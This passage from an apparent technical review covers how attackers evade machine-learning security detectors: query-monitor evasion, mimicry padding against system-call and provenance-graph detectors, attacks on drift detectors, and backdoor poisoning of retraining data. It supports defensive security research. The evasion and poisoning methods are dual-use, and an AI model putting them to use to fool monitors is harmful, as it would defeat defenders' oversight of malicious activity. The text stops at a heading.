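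If two programs in the training data differ by 40 features on average, and a new query differs from an earlier one by only 2, its distance score is $(40-2)/40 = 0.95$. A small model combines the scores to detect whether an attack is under way. Rashid and Such trained it on more than 1,000 simulated situations labelled as attack or no attack, so the monitor needs labelled examples. Once the monitor detects an attack, it returns "malware" whatever the classifier would have decided, so the attacker learns nothing more about the boundary from that result.

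The table shows average evasion rates across six supervised classifiers. The attacker had the classifiers' training data but not their parameters, and didn't know about the monitor.

| Dataset | No monitor (peak) | Three earlier monitors | MalProtect (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 38–58% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 19–50% | 5% |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 62–71% | 6% |

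MalProtect detected these attacks after about six queries on the first two datasets and two on the third. Its false-positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone. The autoencoder error influenced its decisions most, while similarity, the main signal in several earlier monitors, mattered less.

Rashid and Such also tested an adaptive attacker who knew everything about MalProtect, and evasion did not rise significantly. But they report only one such strategy and ran it only on the Android datasets. It changed a limited number of features at a time and removed some in each round. All the attacks took place in feature space, with rules meant to exclude changes that would break the program. The simulated users sent random samples from the training data, whereas real developers may submit several nearly identical versions of a harmless program.

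The monitor also needs queries it can easily identify. When a detector watches a company's computers, the attacker's probes are mixed in with ordinary activity, and picking them out may be as hard as detecting the attack itself.

Later tests of other stateful defences give reason for caution, though they used images rather than malware. A University of Michigan summary describes an attack that works out a monitor's memory and similarity limits, then stays within them. This raised the success rate against prominent monitors from almost 0% to almost 100%. Several newer monitors were claimed to stop this attack completely. One of them, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), links similar queries in a graph and looks for suspicious groups. It has to clear its memory from time to time, but the paper considers it impractical for an attacker to wait for this because an attack takes 6,721 queries on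 average.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) re-tested three of the newer monitors, including that one, and found all three vulnerable. The attacker was allowed to stop when detected and start again after the monitor's memory had expired. Against the strongest monitor, AdvQDet, 39% of attacks succeeded at the size of change used in its original evaluation, and 75.5% succeeded when the changes could be almost twice as large. Randomly altering the inputs before classification reduced success rates by up to 26.5%. The attacker in these tests saw the classifier's scores, which give more information than yes-or-no answers. The paper did not test MalProtect.

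*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes tracking how the model's scores change from one query to the next. It argues that a monitor that waits until queries are near the decision boundary may react too late, because by then the attacker could switch to another account or a substitute model.

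## Can malicious behaviour be made to pass as normal?

Probing can find an undetected version of an attack only if one exists. In 2002, Wagner and Soto showed how, for a whole class of detectors, to check whether one exists without sending any queries. Their method needs a model of the detector and a list of the steps the attack requires.

### When an undetected attack exists

Let $A$ be the set of behaviours that a detector accepts without an alarm, and let $M$ be the set of behaviours that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

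$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

For a detector that watches system calls, each behaviour is a sequence of calls. The set of malicious sequences, $M$, is usually very large because an attacker can do the same harm in many ways, for example by reordering some steps or adding calls that do nothing. Wagner and Soto found that an attacker can issue almost any Linux system call in a form that has no effect, so almost any call can be used as padding.

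Padding can be arbitrarily long, so a program can't check the overlap by listing every sequence. Finite-state models avoid this problem by reading a sequence one call at a time and keeping only a limited memory of earlier calls, called the state. The detector by Forrest and colleagues is a finite-state model when it uses windows of six calls, because its decision about the next call depends only on the previous five. A model of $M$ needs to store only how many of the necessary steps the attacker has completed.

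A program can combine the two models into one that records the state of each, then search it from the moment the attacker takes over. If the search reaches a state where every step of the attack is complete and no alarm has gone off, the path to that state is an undetected attack. If the search runs out of new states first, no such attack exists in the combined model. The search always ends because the number of states is finite, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the models.

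Suppose there are only four calls, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, and the detector accepts a sequence if every pair of neighbouring calls occurred in training. The training data consist of one normal run, `a d b c b`. The attacker needs to make call `c` and later `d`, and can add `a` and `b` anywhere because they have no effect on the attack.

The direct attack, `c d`, raises an alarm because that pair is new. Padding doesn't help, because only `b` can follow `c` and only `c` can follow `b`, so the search alternates between the two and never reaches `d`.

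Adding a second normal run, `b a d`, to the training data introduces only one new pair, `b a`. But the attacker can now use `c b a d`, because every pair in it appears in the training data, even though neither normal run contains `c` followed later by `d`.

| Normal runs in training | Steps the attacker needs | Undetected attack |
|---|---|---|
| `a d b c b` | `c`, then `d` | none |
| `a d b c b` and `b a d` | `c`, then `d` | `c b a d` |
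| `a d b c b` | `d`, then `c` | `d b c` |

The last row has the same detector as the first, but the attacker has found another way to do harm. An empty overlap therefore rules out only the attacks included in the model of $M$, because the search can't find an equally harmful alternative that the tester has overlooked.

The method also applies to detectors that tolerate a few unfamiliar windows, because the state can include a record of recent mismatches. For one rule that considers the last 20 windows, this record multiplies the number of states by about 60,000.

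### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH, a Linux detector developed from the one by Forrest and colleagues. It was the only such system whose source code they could obtain. pH raises alarms and also slows a program down, doubling the delay for each unfamiliar window among the last 128 calls.

The researchers trained pH on a file-transfer server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and confirmed that it detected a publicly available attack on that server. They then built the two models and searched for a padded version of the attack that would cause no mismatches. The first search found none, because three of the attack's calls could not occur on any path that pH accepted.

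The researchers then realised that an attacker could manage without those three calls. The original attack opened an interactive session on the server, but an intruder could do similar damage by creating a hidden account for later use. When the researchers searched for a way to do this, they found an undetected sequence with eight necessary calls spread among more than a hundred that do nothing. Each search took less than a second, and the whole exploration took a few hours once the software was written.

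The sequence caused no mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold would not have helped, and pH would not have slowed the attack down. The attack could pass partly because pH did not check the details of each call, so opening a public file and opening the password file counted as the same event. Wagner and Soto recommended monitoring these details, recording which calls fail, and keeping the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

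The paper acknowledges clear limits to its evidence. The sequence was never turned into a working attack or run against a computer protected by pH. Instead, it was checked with a second program that compared it with the same database of normal behaviour. The tests also covered only one attack on one server with one detector. They show that the risk exists but not how common it is.

The method also assumes that the attacker can take control of a program without raising an alarm. This is often realistic, because corrupting a program's memory may involve no system calls. Even after the takeover, some harm requires no unusual calls. For example, a hijacked mail program could change the wording of messages without triggering any system-call detector. However, an intruder can do only limited damage to the rest of the computer this way.

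### Blind spots set by window length

The window of six calls came from experiments by Forrest's group, in which six was the shortest length that detected every recorded intrusion. Other researchers adopted the number without knowing why it worked. In *Why 6?* (2002), Tan and Maxion traced the number to a single recording.

Their explanation depends on the minimal foreign sequence, a sequence that never occurs in the normal data although every shorter part of it does. In the four-call example, `c b a` is a minimal foreign sequence because `c b` and `b a` both occur in normal runs but the full sequence doesn't. A detector with a window of two accepts `c b a`, but one with a window of three would catch it and so detect the attack `c b a d`.

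To test this, Tan and Maxion generated a million symbols of artificial training data and planted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols in separate test streams. They ran stide, a later version of the Forrest detector, with every window length from two to fifteen. Stide detected a planted sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence.

A second detector, which estimated how likely each symbol was to follow the previous ones, caught every planted sequence at every window length. The test favoured this probability-based detector because the researchers had built the sequences from rare fragments, whereas an attacker trying to look normal would prefer common ones.

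The researchers then examined eleven traces of intrusions and faults from the original mail-server experiments. Ten contained a foreign sequence of only two calls, while the shortest foreign sequence in the eleventh was six calls long. A detector therefore needed a window of six to catch all eleven, though a window of two would have been enough for the other ten. Tan and Maxion add that the six-call sequence may have been unrelated to the attack, since too little training data could also have made it look foreign.

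The best length thus depends on the attacks, and a developer can't work it out from normal data, which by definition contain no foreign sequences. Choosing a longer window as a precaution leads to more false alarms when the training data are incomplete, although Tan and Maxion thought that excess length would only use more computing power. If a harmless sequence of six calls is missing from the training data, every sequence of seven that contains it is missing as well, so lengthening the window can make familiar behaviour unfamiliar but never the reverse.

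Attackers can also exploit the blind spot by arranging an attack so that all its foreign sequences are longer than the window. Tan and Maxion's preliminary results suggested this was possible. Wagner and Soto report that Tan and other colleagues confirmed the danger in follow-up work, using different methods from Wagner and Soto's.

### What a graph loses when it becomes a vector

Padding works well against detectors that use call sequences because these sequences don't record how events are connected. In a provenance graph, everything intruders do remains linked to the program they took over, however many harmless actions they perform in between. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) argued that this complete view of a computer's activity makes detection fundamentally more robust.

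The advantage shrinks when a detector has to compare one graph with another. Most models need a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, but graphs differ in size. Early detectors therefore cut each graph into small fragments and summarised them as a vector. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) identifies two kinds of information that this process discards.

The first is distant history. Unicorn, one of the detectors examined, follows connections for at most three steps, and ProvDetector cuts paths off after ten. If an intruder performs an ordinary action far enough from the point of entry, it produces the same fragment as when a legitimate user performs it. This depth limit has much the same effect as the limited length of a call window.

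The second is the importance of individual events. Suppose a detector sorts fragments into three types and records only the proportion of each. Normal activity is 70% type P, 30% type Q and 0% type R. An attack produces $m$ fragments of type R, and the attacker adds $n$ harmless fragments in the normal 70:30 ratio. If the anomaly score is the sum of the differences from the normal proportions, it equals

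$$s = \frac{0.7m}{m+n} + \frac{0.3m}{m+n} + \frac{m}{m+n} = \frac{2m}{m+n}$$

For an attack with ten malicious fragments and a threshold of 0.1, the results are as follows:

| Harmless fragments added | Share of type R | Anomaly score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | alarm |
| 90 | 10% | 0.20 | alarm |
| 190 | 5% | 0.10 | passes |
| 990 | 1% | 0.02 | passes |

All ten malicious fragments are still in the graph when the score falls below the threshold, though they now make up only a small part of the total. Halving the threshold to 0.05 would roughly double the padding required, from 190 fragments to 390, but would not prevent the evasion.

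### Five graph detectors and one kind of weakness

Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors that reduce graphs to vectors in different ways. In their study, the logs were trustworthy and attackers could add activity only through processes they already controlled. Attackers could not remove any activity, so the original attack stayed intact.

Three of the detectors show how the weakness varies with the summary:

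- StreamSpot gives every fragment equal weight, so enough ordinary fragments can outweigh the malicious ones.
- Unicorn compares proportions, so padding can dilute the attack as in the example above.
- ProvDetector keeps only the 20 most unusual paths in a graph and raises an alarm if at least three of them don't fit its model. Some harmless paths are also very unusual, and copies of one can take up the places that the attack's paths would have occupied.

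The other two were Pagoda, which scores paths by how many unfamiliar events they contain, and an autoencoder that processes the whole graph. All five detected the original attacks but missed the altered versions in every one of more than 100 attack graphs.

The researchers used two sets of recordings. One contained 100 repetitions of an attack through a web browser, and the other was the THEIA recording from DARPA. The table shows roughly how many events they had to add for three of the detectors.

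| Detector | Browser attack: events added | Share of an average benign graph | THEIA: events added | Share of all recorded activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 300,000 | 102% | 80,000 | under 2% |
| Unicorn | 40,000 | 14% | 80,000 | under 2% |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 3% | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The largest figure is more than ten times the size of the browser attack, which averaged 28,000 events. But the attack graphs started small, so the padding brought them up to about the size of a normal graph, and simply counting events would not have detected them. Better-chosen padding also reduced the number of events needed to evade StreamSpot to 40,000. Evading ProvDetector took little padding on both recordings because it keeps the same number of paths however large the graph is.

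The 100% success rate in more than 100 graphs is limited evidence because the tests cover only two different attacks. A hundred of the graphs record the same scenario, and THEIA contributed only one intrusion. An evasion method that worked on only half of all attacks would succeed on both a quarter of the time. Goyal and colleagues also had to rebuild ProvDetector and Pagoda, and they designed the autoencoder themselves as a stand-in for a proprietary system. Their explanation of why evasion works is stronger evidence than the number of graphs, because it follows from how the detectors summarise their data.

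Running the detectors StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together gave little protection. One mixture of padding still triggered two of them, but another evaded all three.

They also compared their specialised method with a general-purpose tool for attacking models that classify graphs. After seven days of training in several configurations, the tool had not once evaded StreamSpot, the simplest of the detectors. The specialised method generated an attempt in less than two seconds. A tester who had used only the general-purpose tool might have concluded that StreamSpot was robust.

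### What the attacker has to know

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can read the system's logs and copy normal behaviour from them. Goyal and colleagues consider this realistic because skilled intruders often gain administrator rights, and even those without them may be able to see which programs are running. But attackers who need administrator rights to learn what normal activity looks like must get them before they can disguise anything, and a detector might catch them at that stage.

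Exact knowledge of the detector mattered less. The researchers tried five values of one setting in each of three detectors, without redesigning the attacks. The evasion rate was 100% for 14 of the 15 values. A few of these successes are weak evidence, because the changed setting had already ruined the detector. At one value, ProvDetector missed every attack even without padding.

The exception was ProvDetector with paths of up to 20 steps instead of ten, which reduced the evasion rate to 86%. It still detected all the unaltered attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from zero to 8%. Longer call windows involve the same trade-off between resisting evasion and avoiding false alarms.

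All the results so far come from edited recordings, but Goyal and colleagues also attacked a running virtual machine. They trained StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector on the activity of a browser visiting two websites, then took over the browser and generated harmless-looking traffic before completing the attack. An attacker who knew which sites the victim had visited evaded all three detectors.

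A second attacker knew only that the browser was running, and visited other popular sites instead. StreamSpot and Unicorn again raised no alarm. ProvDetector didn't either, but some of the added visits appeared among its 20 most unusual paths. An analyst inspecting those paths would have found only harmless web browsing, so the researchers counted this as a partial success.

The main objection to Wagner and Soto's test is that it stopped at a sequence on paper. This demonstration answers that objection by showing that an attacker can produce the necessary padding with ordinary actions such as loading web pages. But a computer that visits two websites is far easier to imitate than one in a busy office, where the attacker must guess the habits of many people and programs. It is still uncertain how closely an attacker can predict normal behaviour at an unfamiliar organisation.

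### A public benchmark and newer detectors

Goyal and colleagues released their code and altered recordings so that others could test new detectors against them. They suggested that detectors might resist these attacks better if they scored individual nodes or events instead of whole graphs, because padding elsewhere in the graph would affect a malicious node's score less. They also proposed using more of the history that the vector discards. R-CAID, a later detector, takes this second approach by tying each node to the root cause of its activity.

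Several newer detectors have done well on the benchmark. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tested SHIELD, a detector that uses a large language model, by adding up to 4,000 events to the CADETS recording. SHIELD's results did not change with 1,000 added events, but with 4,000 its correct alarms fell from 15 to 14 and its false alarms rose from zero to three. The mimicry attack described earlier, which *ProvAgent* and *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* replay, comes from the same benchmark. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, it caused no missed detections but slightly more false alarms, probably because the added events looked odd next to the malicious nodes.

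The SHIELD test used much less padding than the original study, which needed 10,000 to 80,000 added events on THEIA. The two recordings aren't directly comparable, and SHIELD's developers considered 4,000 events excessive because CADETS had only 161 malicious nodes to attach them to. Even so, a detector that withstands 4,000 added events might not withstand 80,000.

These replays are also weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because the benchmark attacks target detectors that judge whole graphs. *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, 2026) reports an attack on node-level detectors that lowered the recall of four of them by an average of 59 percentage points on recorded public datasets.

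Replacing a learned model with handwritten rules would not prevent evasion. Heinzl and Nissl cite an analysis of Sigma rules, a public collection of patterns for spotting suspicious activity in logs. The analysis found that small changes to commands or process details would evade many of the rules.

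## How do detectors that score file features behave under attack?

In the tests on provenance graphs, more padding generally made evasion easier. An attacker can also pad a file on disk with harmless content, but too much padding can make the file unlike any benign one, which may cause an anomaly detector to flag it.

### Why a larger change can backfire

A file can be well on the benign side of a classifier's boundary and still be far from every known benign file, so a distance-based anomaly detector can flag a file that the classifier labels benign.

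Suppose we describe each file by the number of readable strings it contains, $x$, and the number of library functions it uses, $y$, both in hundreds. A classifier labels a file benign if $x+y-5$ is positive. An anomaly detector measures a file's distance from the centre of the benign files, (6, 2), and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds 3. A malicious file starts at (1, 1), and the attacker can add strings and functions but can't remove any. The shortest path across the classifier's boundary is to add equal amounts of both.

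| Added to each feature | Altered file | Classifier score | Distance from benign centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | −3 | 5.10 | both flag it |
| 2 | (3, 3) | 1 | 3.16 | only the anomaly detector flags it |
| 3 | (4, 4) | 3 | 2.83 | passes both |
| 5 | (6, 6) | 7 | 4.00 | only the anomaly detector flags it |
| 8 | (9, 9) | 13 | 7.62 | only the anomaly detector flags it |

The classifier passes every version with more than 1.5 added to each feature, and its score keeps rising as more is added. The anomaly detector passes only versions with about 2.3 to 3.7 added.

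An attacker who knew where the benign files were could move to (6, 2) instead. That point has the same classifier score as (4, 4), but its distance from the benign centre is zero. The anomaly detector therefore mainly hinders attackers who try to evade only the classifier.

### CADE measures distance from class centres

The most direct evidence on this effect comes from drift detectors, which flag new files that differ from a classifier's training data so that an analyst can check them. Two of these, CADE and Transcendent, are supervised because they learn from files labelled by class, such as benign and malicious. But like anomaly detectors, they score how poorly a file fits their training data.

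Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, start with an autoencoder and add a rule about distances. For two training files $i$ and $j$, let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between their compressed versions, and let $y_{ij}$ be 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\,\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2\right]$$

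The first part is the ordinary reconstruction error for a file. The part in brackets pulls files of the same class together and pushes files of different classes at least $m$ apart. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts.

CADE then finds the centre of each class in the compressed space. Let $d_c(x)$ be a file's distance from the centre of class $c$, and $\tilde{d}_c$ the median distance for that class's training files. The drift score is

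$$A(x) = \min_c \frac{|d_c(x)-\tilde{d}_c|}{b\cdot\operatorname{median}_j |d_c(x_j)-\tilde{d}_c|}$$

where $b$ is a constant. The denominator measures how much distances usually vary within the class, so a widely scattered class tolerates larger differences. CADE flags a file if its score exceeds 3.5, which means that it fits none of the classes.

Suppose five benign training files lie at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 from their centre, $b$ is 1.5, and the malicious class is too far away to matter. The median distance is 1.0 and the denominator is 0.15. A new file at distance 1.3 scores 2.0 and passes, while one at 2.0 scores 6.7 and raises an alarm. A file exactly at the centre also scores 6.7, because the score rises when a file is unusually close to the centre as well as when it is unusually far away.

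Class labels contribute a great deal to CADE's performance. Yang, Guo and colleagues hid one of eight Android malware families from training, tested how well detectors could find its samples among later files, and repeated this for each family. CADE's average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for a plain autoencoder that used the same scoring rule but ignored the labels. The test contained no benign apps, so it doesn't show how well CADE separates malware from harmless software.

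Files that look unfamiliar to a detector don't always come from a new malware family. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE on a security company's Windows malware. With ten known families in training, its F1 score for detecting 160 unseen families was 0.95. With 15 known families, the score fell to 0.87, mainly because some new variants of the known families looked stranger than the unseen families did. The researchers left deliberate attacks to future work and assumed that nobody had poisoned or mislabelled the training data.

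### Transcendent measures distance from a boundary

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, use a statistical method called conformal evaluation. It compares a new file with earlier files of the class that the classifier has assigned it to. Each file gets a nonconformity score, $\alpha$, which is higher the less typical the file is of the class. If the class has $n$ earlier files, the new file's p-value is

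$$p(x) = \frac{\left|\{j : \alpha_j \ge \alpha(x)\}\right|}{n}$$

A file's p-value is the share of earlier files that are at least as atypical as it is. A low p-value suggests that the classifier's decision is unreliable, so Transcendent sets the file aside. Only the ranking of the scores matters, as in the rule that sets a threshold at the $k$-th highest validation score.

Credibility is the p-value for the predicted class, and confidence is one minus the highest p-value for any other class. If the classifier calls a file benign, and the file's p-values are 0.32 for benign and 0.08 for malicious, the prediction has a credibility of 0.32 and a confidence of 0.92. Some users of the method multiply the two, which gives about 0.29 here.

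Transcendent works with many definitions of $\alpha$, its score for how atypical a file is. For linear classifiers, Barbero and colleagues use the negative of the distance from the decision boundary, so the files closest to the boundary count as the least typical. This makes sense for spotting doubtful decisions, but it lets an attacker make a malicious file look more typical by moving it further past the boundary than evasion requires.

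In the example above, the centre of the benign files is 2.1 units from the boundary. If every benign training file is within 3 units of the centre, none can be more than 5.1 units from the boundary, while the altered file at (9, 9) is 9.2 units from it. Every benign training file is therefore less typical by this measure than the altered file, which gets a p-value of 1, the highest possible. The detector that measures distance from the centre would flag the same file. Barbero and colleagues note that distance from a class centre can also serve as $\alpha$, so the weakness comes from using distance from the boundary, not from using p-values.

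Transcendent did well against ordinary change over time. Barbero and colleagues trained an Android classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, with about 259,000 apps in all. Without Transcendent, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. Transcendent set aside an average of about 26 apps a day. Two of its three versions kept the F1 score on the remaining apps above 0.8 for two years, and the classifier would have missed every malicious app that these two versions set aside. The malware had changed for many reasons, but nobody had designed it to evade Transcendent.

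### An attack must get past both the classifier and the analyst

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested drift detectors against an attacker who deliberately tries to defeat them. The defender uses a neural-network classifier and one of two drift detectors, CADE or Transcendent. Each month, an analyst inspects the 500 files with the strongest signs of drift and blocks any malware among them. An altered malicious file succeeds only if the classifier labels it benign and its drift score ranks it outside the top 500.

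The experiments used Windows files from the Bodmas dataset and Android apps from the Androzoo dataset. The Bodmas test month had 6,212 files, so the analyst could inspect about 8% of them. The Androzoo test month had 4,103 apps, so the analyst could inspect about 12%.

The attacker could only increase feature values, since removing content might break the malware. On Bodmas, only 17 of the 2,381 features could be changed without damaging the file or its behaviour. The researchers gave the attacker far more freedom on Androzoo, assuming that any of its 16,978 yes-or-no features could be switched on. They altered the feature values rather than the files, so whether working malware could have the altered values depends on these rules.

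The attacker knew 10% of the defender's benign and malicious training files and used them to build substitute models. A substitute classifier $f$ and a substitute for CADE's encoder $E$ led to different attacks. Each attack looked for a single change $u$ that would work on as many malicious files $x$ as possible:

$$\min_u\ \text{loss}\big(f(x+u),\,\text{benign}\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_u\ \lVert E(x+u)-c_{\text{benign}}\rVert^2$$

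One version of the attack pushes malware across the classifier's boundary, and the other moves it towards the centre of the benign files in the compressed space. The results are averages over 30 runs.

Both attacks worked very well against the classifier alone. The table shows the share of malware that the classifier labeled benign. The larger autoencoder compresses each file to 128 numbers and the smaller one to 8.

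| Dataset and limit on the change | Substitute classifier | Larger substitute autoencoder | Smaller substitute autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 0.25 | 77.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| Bodmas, 0.5 | 97.6% | 97.4% | 92.5% |
| Bodmas, 0.75 | 100% | over 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Bodmas, 1 | 100% | over 99.9% | 95.6% |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 72.1% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Androzoo, 100 features | 74.3% | 71.6% | 73.6% |
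| Androzoo, 200 features | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 98.9% | 94.9% | 95.4% |

On Bodmas, a limit of 1 let the attacker raise a feature only as far as its highest value in the training data. An altered file could therefore combine feature values in a way that no training file did, even if no single value was extreme.

### Larger changes helped CADE but not Transcendent

With CADE added, making an already large change to a file even larger could reduce the attack's success. The combinations of high feature values were unlike anything in training, so CADE's autoencoder placed the altered files far from the benign centre. Success fell faster for changes generated with the substitute classifier, which did not account for that centre.

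On Androzoo, when the attacker chose from the 200 most useful features, raising the number of changes from 50 to 100 reduced success for the substitute classifier and the smaller autoencoder. Success could rise again when the attacker made 200 changes chosen from 1,000 features, because the larger set included additional useful features.

These results don't mean that more freedom makes an attacker weaker. Let $U_\varepsilon$ be all the changes allowed under limit $\varepsilon$, and $S(u)$ the share of malware that gets past both defences with change $u$. Every change allowed under a limit of 0.5 is also allowed under a limit of 1, so

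$$\max_{u\in U_1} S(u) \;\ge\; \max_{u\in U_{0.5}} S(u)$$

A higher limit could never hurt an attacker who searched for the best change overall. Success fell because each attack was optimised against one substitute model, and none targeted the classifier and the drift detector together. An attacker who expected CADE could try changes of several sizes on a substitute and keep the best one. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) shows more generally that an attack on a classifier can include a penalty that reduces the signs of drift it leaves.

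Transcendent behaved differently from CADE when both used the same kind of autoencoder. Against Transcendent, large changes made using the substitute classifier succeeded more often than those made using the substitute autoencoders, because they pushed files far past the boundary, where Transcendent scores them as typical. Both detectors used the same kind of compressed space, so the difference came from how each measures distance within it.

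A detector's resistance to attack also depends on the compressed space it uses. When Yang, Lie and Papernot ran Transcendent on the last internal layer of the defender's classifier instead of the autoencoder, attacks succeeded much more often on Bodmas. Training had not forced this layer to keep benign and malicious files far apart, so malware didn't have to move as far to reach the benign files.

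The analyst inspects only the 500 strangest files each month, so an altered file passes if it looks less strange than the 500th. This makes evasion easier in months with many odd but harmless files. The test compared each altered file only with that month's unaltered files, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker sent hundreds of altered files at once and they were also ranked against each other.

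### More poisoned files can crowd each other out

The same study tested a form of poisoning called a backdoor. The attacker adds the change $u$ to benign files and gets them into the defender's retraining data. The files are harmless and correctly labelled, so a quick check reveals nothing wrong. The attacker hopes the retrained model will associate $u$ with benign software and accept malware that carries it.

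The poisoning attack also worked against the classifier alone. On Bodmas, with the largest change allowed, adding 100 poisoned files to the 22,306 original training files gave success rates of 87.1% to 100%, depending on the substitute model. But the same change had already evaded the unpoisoned classifier 95.6% to 100% of the time, so poisoning added little there. It helped more on Androzoo when the attacker could change only 50 features, where 4,000 poisoned files raised the success rate from about 72% to about 87%.

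Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against CADE and against Transcendent with CADE's kind of autoencoder. The autoencoder has to rebuild each poisoned file accurately, so it must keep their compressed versions distinguishable. Room near the benign centre is limited, and Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that the autoencoder learns to put files carrying the change farther away, where the drift detector is more likely to detect them.

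Their measurements support this explanation in some settings but not all. The table shows the average distance of such files from the benign centre at the smallest and largest numbers of poisoned files (100 and 1,000 on Bodmas, 500 and 4,000 on Androzoo). Each row has its own scale, so distances can only be compared within a row.

| Defender's autoencoder | Change from substitute classifier | Change from larger autoencoder | Change from smaller autoencoder |
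|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, 8 numbers | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.05 → 1.78 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
| Bodmas, 128 numbers | 0.172 → 0.143 | 0.229 → 0.148 | 0.631 → 0.592 |
| Androzoo, 8 numbers | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.97 → 2.18 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| Androzoo, 128 numbers | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.35 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

The crowding is clearest on Bodmas with the 8-number autoencoder, where one distance doubled. With the 128-number autoencoder, more poisoning brought the files closer to the benign centre, as the attacker would want. Androzoo has many more features and training files, which may explain why even 128 numbers were not enough there. Changes chosen with the substitute classifier mostly avoided the problem, probably because they weren't aimed at the crowded area.

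A defender can't rely on this effect, because the attacker decides how many poisoned files to send and can stop before they crowd each other. The experiment also simplified retraining by adding only poisoned files. Real retraining data would include ordinary new files too, which could weaken the backdoor or change how the autoencoder uses its space.

### Evidence on one-class models

CADE and Transcendent know what malware looks like, but a one-class autoencoder has only its rebuilding error to go on. If $R(x)$ is the rebuilt version of a file $x$, an attacker who knows the network can look for a small change $\delta$ that lowers this error:

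$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert (x+\delta)-R(x+\delta)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

If $R$ always returned the closest point in a fixed set of normal-looking files, a change of size $\varepsilon$ could reduce the score by at most $\varepsilon$. But in a real autoencoder, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. If the output can move up to $L$ times as far as the input, the most that can be guaranteed is

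$$s(x+\delta) \ge s(x)-(1+L)\,\varepsilon$$

With a score of 6 and a threshold of 2, the attacker would need a change of at least 4 to evade the ideal version. With $L=4$, a change of 0.8 might be enough.

An autoencoder may also fail to flag files with extreme feature values. Suppose benign files have about three readable strings for every library function, and a simple autoencoder learns this ratio to compress the two counts to one number. It perfectly rebuilds the counts for a file with 6 strings and 2 functions, but also for one with 60 strings and 20 functions, which is 57 units away from the first and unlike any benign file. The autoencoder flags files that break the pattern it learned, so an attacker who keeps to the pattern can raise both counts without limit.

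*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of such attacks. The researchers wrote that earlier work on small deliberate changes had concentrated on supervised image classifiers. Their autoencoders monitored an industrial testbed, and the anomalies were periods when researchers physically attacked it. An attacker who altered the sensor data could disguise these periods as normal, especially by using the network's gradients to choose the changes. Sensor readings, unlike malware, don't have to keep working after a change, so the study shows a weakness of autoencoders but not how easily malware could exploit it.

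The CBiGAN detector by Wijayasiri and colleagues compares an image of a file with a rebuilt version. Its score combines the pixel differences between the two with differences that another network detects. Trained on 3,798 benign Windows files, the detector reached an AUC of 81.6% on malware from 214 families. With 15,000 benign files, the AUC rose to 86.4%. The researchers kept the version that did best on the test data, which could inflate these results, but the model trained on 15,000 files also reached an AUC of 85.7% on separate validation files.

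Even without an attacker, this detector scores a lot of malware as close to normal. Catching 95% of the malware meant flagging more than 40% of benign files. Its average precision was 97%, but random ranking would have scored about 81% because 81% of the test files were malicious. On nine older malware families from a Microsoft dataset, the larger model's AUC ranged from 31.4% to 92.5% and was below 50% for three. The detector tended to score malware from those three families as more normal than benign files, so many samples might evade it without being modified.

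Wijayasiri and colleagues' detector achieved an AUC of 88.6% on one family of obfuscated malware, and they take this as a sign that it can cope with disguised code. But that malware dates from 2015 or earlier, long before the detector existed. They did not test the detector against altered malware or packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code inside the file. They call resistance to adaptive attackers an open problem for every detector that examines files without running them.

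## What if the attacker can influence what counts as normal?

Most of the attacks described so far modify malware to evade a detector that has already been trained. An attacker can also influence what the detector learns, so that it classifies unmodified malware as normal.

Anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable to tampering with their training data, because usually nobody has checked that data item by item, and regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add to it.

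A common safeguard is to retrain only on activity that raised no alarm. But a detector with 70% recall misses 30% of malicious items, which then enter the training set as examples of normal activity. These are the items the detector is worst at recognising, and retraining on them is likely to make it even worse at recognising them.

Some systems also store old examples and reuse them at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted example affects every later version of the detector. The detector in that paper learns from labels, but an anomaly detector that stores benign examples would have the same problem.

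### Accidental contamination

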